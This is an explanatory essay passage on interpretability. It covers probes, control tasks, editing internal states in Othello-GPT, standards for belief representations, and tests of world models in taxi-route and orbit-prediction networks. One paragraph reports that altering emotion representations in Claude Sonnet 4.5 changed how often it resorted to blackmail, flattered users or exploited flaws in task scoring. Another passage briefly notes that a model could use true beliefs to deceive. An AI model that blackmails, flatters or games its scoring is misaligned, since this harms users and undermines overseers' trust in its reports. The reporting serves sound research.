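Before researchers can alter the internal state that represents something, they have to find it. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. To test whether the garden chatbot keeps track of which garden a question is about, they could give it several thousand questions about the Okayama and Tokyo gardens and record one layer's activity at the last word of each question as a list of numbers. They label each list with the right city, train the probe on most of the lists and test it on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "Okayama" if the total is positive and "Tokyo" if it is negative. Training the probe doesn't change the chatbot's weights, and the probe receives only the recorded numbers, not the question.

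Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a successful probe is enough to show that the activity carries information about the property. If half the questions concern each garden, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the city. A probe whose loss averages 0.2 bits on new questions then shows that the activity carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the city. This notion of information is weaker than Dretske's, under which information can't be false, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* allows that other notions of carrying information may be less strict.

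*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, warns that it is less clear what else a good score shows. The probe may have inferred the city from traces of the question's wording, or the network may contain the information but never use it.

### How much of the work the probe does

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure the probe's own contribution. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "garden" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. ELMo can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy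 on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the second does nearly as well on nonsense, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we can't tell whether the probe relied on something irrelevant. It doesn't prove that the information is absent.

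*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. The task gives each word a single random label, so memorising is the best strategy, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels falls substantially when the network has random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret as an exact quantity, but researchers still need a comparison of this kind, and they now design it around the particular shortcut they suspect.

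*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control to test probes that separate successful internal states from failed ones in two language models. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe might have learned only to recognise the position. The control therefore shuffled the success and failure labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

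### Moving a state along a direction

Even with better controls, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. For example, a probe might work out the layout of the flower patches from the dances in a beehive even if no bee ever compares two dances. To find out whether a network uses the information a probe has found, researchers change the network's internal state and see whether the output changes as predicted.

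Suppose that the chatbot's internal state consists of just two numbers, and that they are (2, 1) when someone asks in July what time the Okayama garden closes. A linear probe for the city has the weights 0.6 and 0.8, so its total is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

The total is positive, so the probe answers "Okayama". The two weights also define a direction, and an experimenter can move the state three units backwards along it:

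new state = (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4)

The probe's total is now −1.0, so its output is "Tokyo". The experimenter then runs the remaining layers from the new state. If the Okayama garden closes at six in summer and the Tokyo one at five, the chatbot's answer should change from six to five, provided these layers use the same information as the probe.

But the remaining layers might multiply the two numbers by 0.8 and −0.6 instead. The total would then be 1.0 for both the old state and the new one, so the answer would stay the same. The probe would have found real information about the city, but the chatbot would not be using it to answer the question.

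An edit can also change too much. If the first number on its own encodes whether the visitor is writing in English, the experimenter has also altered that information by reducing the number from 2 to 0.2, and this might be the cause of any change in the answer.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods concerns the board game Othello. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had trained a language model on lists of chess moves. The model learned to predict legal moves and seemed to keep track of the board, but they did not examine what form any internal board took. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did so for Othello, which is simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and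 the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each disc.

Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, and its internal states are lists of 512 numbers. It received each game as a sequence of squares and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version, trained on about 112,000 games between human players, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02%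 of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, but they still got about 25% wrong on the untrained network. An untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so if these probes could compute the board from the moves, they would probably have done better on it.

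Next, Li and colleagues edited the encoded board. They used gradient descent to adjust the network's internal state, rather than its weights, until the probe's output for one disc changed to the opposite colour. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit over five layers. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If ten moves were legal, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

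Across a thousand positions, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 by the same standard without the edit. Each illegal move it predicts displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every seventeen positions. In another thousand cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Those boards can't have appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have memorized which moves usually follow them.

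### From black and white to "mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes the board linearly in terms of "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (discs of the opponent). Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" got up to 99.6% of squares right, while linear probes for black and white got at most 75%. Li and colleagues had probed for black and white, and concluded that the encoding was non-linear. Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits the task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

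It also explains why the first linear probes failed. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. Then

colour of the disc = whose disc it is × whose turn it is

where +1 is black and −1 is white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, so it can't compute this product, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the criticism that the first non-linear probes may have computed the board themselves. They probably did part of this computation, by converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white, but the network had already done the harder part, working out which discs had been flipped. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for linear probes, rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last.

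The new encoding also made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the internal state at each layer, much as in the two-gardens calculation. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73.

The board does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the thirtieth move, halfway through a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods may work once few squares are empty. Edits in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the predictions still depended on the board even if the network had another way to find legal moves.

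Later studies extended the result to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and that the models had learned very similar features. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one network, but the similarity doesn't show what the models do with those features.

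*MetaOthello* (2026) tests that separately, using networks that learned more than one version of the game. It reports that directions found under the standard rules could also be used to edit the network's representation of the board under a variant called DelFlank, with comparable accuracy, even though the probes for the two games had only moderately similar weights. Comparing probe weights alone would have underestimated how much the two games had in common inside the network.

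The reason the edits have to cover several layers is less clear. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the internal state to scratch paper on which successive layers build up the board while also using what is already there. If so, other layers could still use the original board after an edit to one layer. The usual remedy is to edit every layer, but *MetaOthello* acknowledges that this may push the network harder than necessary. An excessive push might explain garbled predictions, but it would not easily explain predictions that match the legal moves on a particular altered board.

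### Harding's three conditions

Harding turns ideas like Dretske's, that a representation is an indicator with a function, into conditions that researchers can test. On Harding's account, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information to do its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

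To meet the second condition, an edit that erases information must change the output in the way that losing that information would. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" by giving "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. An experimenter then erases the information that the subject is singular. If the model was using that information, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. If "was" rises to 99% instead, the edit must have disturbed something else. Harding therefore recommends using other probes to check that an edit leaves other properties alone. The edit should also make the information harder to recover for every plausible probe, not just the one that guided the edit, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state.

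To test for misrepresentation, an experimenter starts with a mistake the model has made. Suppose a model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the internal state to encode "waltzes" as a noun should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical.

Othello-GPT clearly meets the first condition. It also seems to meet the second, since the edits changed the predicted moves just as the rules require. Harding warns that gradient descent, which Li and colleagues used, may also alter other information. But an edit that disturbed many other squares would often have led to wrong moves elsewhere on the board, which would have counted as errors in the scoring.

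On the third condition, misrepresentation is possible in principle, because an edited state misrepresents the real board and leads to moves that are illegal on it. A stronger test would take a game in which the network makes an illegal prediction without any editing, and check whether correcting its internal board state fixes the error. The version trained on human games would provide plenty of cases, since about one in nineteen of its predictions was illegal.

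*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions make representation relative to a task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general. This is a drawback if the aim is to explain a network's behaviour as a whole. It also matters for whether a network has knowledge, because we expect someone who knows where the discs are to be able to use that information for more than one purpose, and Othello-GPT only predicts moves.

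The same work also proposes dropping the condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That may be right about explanation, but a state can be right about the board, in the sense that matters for belief, only if it could also be wrong.

### When a representation amounts to a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more. They look for a state by which a language model marks statements as true or false and which then affects what it writes. They set four conditions, which a state can meet to different degrees:

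- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state should mostly be right on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" comes out as true, its negation should come out as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
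- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

A probe can be accurate without detecting what it was trained to detect. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. On one set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original data, rather than truth itself.

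Coherence alone is no better, because other properties follow the same logical rules as truth. For example, if every statement in the data is easy to verify online, "true" may be hard to distinguish from "true and easy to verify online".

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. A model might therefore represent truth in several ways rather than one.

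Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is about to go out in the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that uses this information should stop recommending an umbrella and perhaps suggest a newspaper instead. Such tests are harder to design than tests that edit a model's representation of a game board, because a model could use true beliefs to deceive people as well as to inform them.

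Othello-GPT's encoding of the board does well on accuracy and use, though the evidence for its coherence is partial. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and since the probe reads nearly every square correctly, it must usually read the same board from both. But the network has no way to express "this disc is not mine" or to join two claims with "and", so researchers can't test whether its encoding follows the rules of logic.

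Whether the network meets the uniformity condition depends on whether the squares are read as "black" or "white", or as "mine" or "theirs". The direction for "mine" works throughout the game, but the direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move, which Herrmann and Levinstein would count as a change in the way of reading. Still, uniformity is meant to hold across different subjects, so a single game is a narrow test of it, and *MetaOthello* adds only variants of the same game.

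So the network represents the board, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it has a general mark of truth. Whether that rules out knowledge depends on how much we require of belief. Dretske's rat can't negate a sentence either, yet Dretske thought its internal state was at least the beginnings of a belief. By that less demanding standard, and by Stalnaker's, Othello-GPT has some claim to know where the discs are. The strength of that claim depends partly on whether its predictions remain accurate when play becomes unusual.

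### Features in large language models

Researchers can choose what to look for in a network that only plays Othello, but they can't list in advance everything a large language model might represent. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list. It is a second network that learns a very large set of features and rebuilds each of the model's internal states from only a few of them. Researchers then look at what activates each feature.

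In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues used this method to find millions of features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures. It reached its highest levels only when the bridge itself was present, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

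Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was an AI without one. Afterwards, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system uses the feature to produce its output. The experiment shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, which is what Harding's second condition concerns. A closer parallel to the Othello edits would replace the feature with one for another bridge during a question about San Francisco and test whether the details in the answer changed to match.

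In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering them changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, judges these representations by Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and finds the evidence strongest for use. Related emotions have similar representations, which gives some support for coherence, but the work does not establish uniformity across subjects. Accuracy hardly applies, because an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate but not true.

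Even when a network uses a representation, Zare distinguishes between the representation having some effect and having the right one. Fear in an animal changes, in a coordinated way, what it attends to, remembers and is ready to do. The edits to Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, but they do not yet show that its representation of fear plays this coordinating role.

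## Whether networks learn one coherent model or many shortcuts

Editing an internal state can show what that state does, but a network may have many other ways of reaching its answers. Some may be shortcuts, which work only because of a quirk in the training data. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Another network played the video game Breakout skilfully until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

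### Why accurate prediction does not settle the matter

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of an imaginary version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

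Vafa and colleagues prove that a program that allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history also allows exactly the legal games. Being nearly right about the next move guarantees much less, because different positions can allow the same moves for a long time. If the first column holds 3 discs in one grid and 500 in another, the legal moves may not differ until players drop 500 more discs into that column in each grid.

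### Two routes to one crossing

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and they use a compression score to test whether this holds. Histories that lead to different states should differ in at least one allowed continuation, and they use distinction scores to test this.

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same hotel. One drives east and then north, the other north and then east, and both arrive at the same crossing, A. A third taxi has gone north twice and is at crossing B. A driver can go east twice and then north from A, but there is no second street east from B. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each move in it a probability above 1%.

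| Route so far | Crossing | East | Then east | Then north | Does the network allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | A | 60% | 45% | 30% | Yes |
| North, east | A | 55% | 40% | 0.4% | No |
| North, north | B | 50% | 35% | 20% | Yes |

This invented network fails the compression test because it treats the two routes to A differently. It also fails to distinguish the first taxi's position from the third's, since it allows the same continuation from both. An experimenter who checked only the next move would have found nothing wrong, because going east is legal in all three cases.

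The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and one mismatch was enough to fail the pair. If mismatches were independent, a network that mishandled only 2.3% of continuations would fail half the pairs.

The researchers built a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 crossings and generated routes between them. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One network learned from shortest paths and another from shortest paths with some random variation, as if traffic had changed the best route. A third learned from random walks.

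| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the crossing | Compression | Distinction: differences found | Distinction: differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first network produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, like detours around closed roads, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at 10% of turns, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time with detours at half its turns.

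Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their program had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the real map.

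They found a similar contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games had a compression score of 0.98, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. With random detours at 10% of moves, 97% of the first version's games were still valid, compared with 5% of the second's. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid, which may be why the first version learned more about the rules. But the random games vastly outnumbered the championship games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

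### Having a map and losing one's place on it

Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi networks mainly by their outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of crossings, when the taxi was there, they could tell from this activity at least nine times out of ten. They also edited the activity to encode a different crossing, one move from the destination. For 94% of the crossings they could test, the network then usually chose the move that led from the new crossing to the destination.

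The network also seems to have a transition model. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the representation of a crossing and gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next crossing grew most for 77% of streets.

The network's mistakes come largely from losing track of the taxi's position on this map. It packs the representations of about 4,500 crossings into a small part of its internal space, so they overlap. The signal for the taxi's real position is usually strong enough to prevent errors, but it weakens when a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The signal for another crossing can then be stronger, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. Many of these mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because crossings with the same legal turns have similar representations.

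A network can fail a compression test even when it correctly identifies where two routes meet. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network placed both routes at the correct shared crossing in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still identified the shared crossing almost every time. Its tracking of location failed later, during the continuations. When they strengthened the signal for the correct crossing after every move, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their diagnosis but leaves many failures unexplained.

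The 2024 conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. The same methods reliably identified only 13% of crossings in the network trained on shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on varied paths. But both networks represented the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns, which probably explains some of their success.

Changing what a network predicts may help as well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, describe networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. In a comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this increased the share of street connections recoverable by a probe from 82% to 95% but barely changed the compression score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once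 improved the compression score of networks trained on shortest paths.

### How a network extrapolates to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a network learns something new, rather than what it has already learned. A few examples fit many different rules, so any learner must favour some kinds of rule over others, a preference called its inductive bias. If pretraining has given a network a model of a city, the network should use that model when it learns a new fact about the city.

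Suppose an experimenter assigns each crossing a colour, red or blue, at random. The experimenter fine-tunes the network on a hundred routes labelled with the colour of their final crossing, then asks it for the colours at the end of other routes. The experimenter repeats this a hundred times, each time with new colours and a fresh copy of the original network. Vafa and colleagues call this an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read internal activity as other probes do. It has two measures:

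respecting state = P(same answer | the two inputs lead to the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | the two inputs lead to different states)

A network that always answered "red" would perfectly meet the requirement to treat inputs with the same state alike, but it would never distinguish between different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that a perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

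They applied the same method to Othello, using board positions where they had previously used crossings. A pretrained transformer whose top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same design without pretraining scored higher on both, at 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures pretraining had not made the network rely more on the state of the board.

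But pretraining clearly helped with real tasks about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained one was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. Across five network designs, better scores on the probe tended to go with better performance on such tasks, so the probe measures something useful, though it can miss part of what a particular network has learned.

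The networks also tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards they got wrong often still had the correct legal moves. This grouping looks like a shortcut, since training a network only to predict moves does little to make it track anything else, but it doesn't rule out a finer representation. The random-walk taxi network groups crossings in much the same way and also has a detailed map.

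### Accurate orbits and a meaningless law of force

Their experiment with planets was inspired by the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

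Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions match the true values exactly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force on a planet. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the orbit alone doesn't determine the force. The fine-tuning data therefore included the true force at two points on each test orbit, which left distance as the only variable.

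The network's predictions were still poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁))

which leaves out the distance altogether. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times. They concluded that the transformer behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb and no general law.

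They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so this is weak evidence about whether a language model can apply a law it has read about.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced the failure to the experiment's set-up and made three changes.

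They first examined how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Every token started as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. The best linear probe recovered positions from the tokens with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances on which the force depends.

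The bins were not too coarse. There were too many of them for the amount of data, and fewer, wider bins gave a better spatial map. In a simplified test with one oscillating coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Halving the number of bins therefore reduces the error in the map by a factor of about 2.5. Very wide bins make predictions imprecise, however, so Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

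That made the network less stable. Small errors grew as it based each new prediction on its earlier ones, and simulated planets flew off into space or fell into the sun. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

It still didn't learn Newton's law until they shortened its context, the number of earlier positions it could use, to two. Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough to predict the next one if the sun's mass is known. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

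next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is on the circle. A network given only two positions needs to compute this pull, while a network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend the curve.

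| Positions available | R² of a probe for the force | R² of a probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues concede the main finding, that the original network had not learned Newton's law and that its accurate predictions were no sign that it had. Even with better inputs, a network with a long context learned to fit ellipses. But they refute the idea that transformers can't come to represent forces by learning to predict orbits. They also show that a network without Newton's model may have another coherent model instead of a collection of shortcuts. The network that fitted ellipses predicted distant positions more accurately, because noise in any one position affected it less.

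Their result also has limits. They used the same sun for every orbit, whereas the 2025 experiment varied the sun's mass, which can't be inferred from two positions, so a context of two would not have been enough there. They chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. Because they relied on probes, it is unclear whether the network would use the force it encodes when learning a new task.

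Mitchell describes the computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be next month. Only a simulation with forces can show how Earth's orbit would change if the sun were 5% heavier. The network that fits ellipses is like an orrery. It could support knowledge of where Mars will be, as Kepler's laws did for astronomers before Newton, but not of what would happen if the sun's mass changed.

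### Compact circuits and parallel mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that general rules and shortcuts can coexist in one network. Their clearest example of a general rule comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and got others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all new sums right.

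By then it had developed a compact circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one procedure. The circuit treats each number as an angle and combines the angles with formulas such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* × cos *b* − sin *a* × sin *b*

On a circle with 113 steps, a turn of 55 steps followed by one of 71 ends at step 13, so the circuit needs no separate rule for starting again at 0. A single circle would score 12 and 14 nearly as high as 13. The network therefore combines circles that turn at five different speeds, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. Training also penalised large weights, which gradually removed the memorised sums.

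Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several mechanisms to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is about 92, while others compute that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce the answer 95. None of these mechanisms is a memorised answer, and each can help with other sums, so a network's success isn't a fluke just because it relies on several mechanisms.

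The mechanisms within a model can conflict. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that uses only an argument's form to judge whether it is valid. Other mechanisms respond to the plausibility of what the argument says and can outweigh this circuit, so a model may reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than language models at overriding their shortcuts and at looking for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that a language model's success doesn't justify the trust we would place in a person who did equally well.

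In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated a language model's general mechanisms from its narrow ones by removing weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. Its memory for isolated facts therefore seems to depend heavily on narrow mechanisms. That is no reason to deny that it knows those facts, since nobody could work out from general principles that Koraku-en is in Okayama.

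### What tracking states leaves out

Even a perfectly coherent model of how things change may fall short of understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. If the machine finds a number that divides 641, a certain stretch of dominoes falls. The stretch stays up. A system that tracked every domino could predict this and explain that no neighbouring domino had fallen, but it would miss the better explanation, that 641 is prime.

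Gupta and Pruthi make similar points about mathematics and physics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between orbits, as in Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

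Defenders could reply that a world model might include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, defenders can explain away every failure of understanding by adding another one, which makes their claim impossible to refute. This is a fair objection to the general claim that understanding consists of having a world model, but a claim about one network would still be testable, since researchers could intervene on any state that seemed to encode whether the number is prime.

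Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that AI systems could understand things, and their argument doesn't show that a system which only tracks states lacks knowledge. Such a system might know that the dominoes will stay up without understanding why, just as many people know that aspirin relieves headaches but not how.

### How much coherence knowledge needs

People's mental maps aren't fully coherent either. In 1978 the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to think Reno is east of San Diego, apparently because Nevada is east of California. Reno is further west, but people who make this mistake still know that it is in Nevada. People also tend to reject valid arguments when they find the conclusion hard to believe. If knowledge required a model with no contradictions, hardly anyone would know any geography or logic.

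It seems more reasonable to require coherence only about the particular fact. Suppose a network allows a left turn at a crossing after one route but not after another, although the street is open both times. Its answer then depends on the taxi's route as well as on whether the street exists, so a right answer may be partly luck. The network trained on shortest paths might know that a series of turns leads to the hotel without knowing which streets meet at each crossing along the way.

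The random-walk network has a better claim to know the streets, because its turns usually depend on a representation of the right crossing. When it makes an error, it is more like a driver who knows the streets but is wrong about which crossing he has reached.

People who think knowledge is an internal model can easily distinguish this driver from one who never learned the streets. Those who think knowledge is an ability have more difficulty, because both drivers may make the same wrong turn, but they can ask what each driver would do if the fog lifted. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they strengthened the signal for the taxi's position, and the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

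## Whether trained systems can find things out for themselves

The taxi networks learned about Manhattan from routes that researchers had generated from an existing map. A driver in an unmapped town would have to explore it, guess where the streets lead and check those guesses. Researchers disagree about whether language models can form and test hypotheses of their own or can only apply and pass on what people have already found out.

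### Passing knowledge on and adding to it

Alison Gopnik, who ran the blicket experiments with children, is a leading defender of the first view. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, distinguish two abilities that human cultures depend on. Imitation passes on what earlier people discovered, and innovation adds to it. They argue that language models are powerful imitators because they extract patterns from what people have written, but that adding to knowledge requires acting on the world and seeing what happens.

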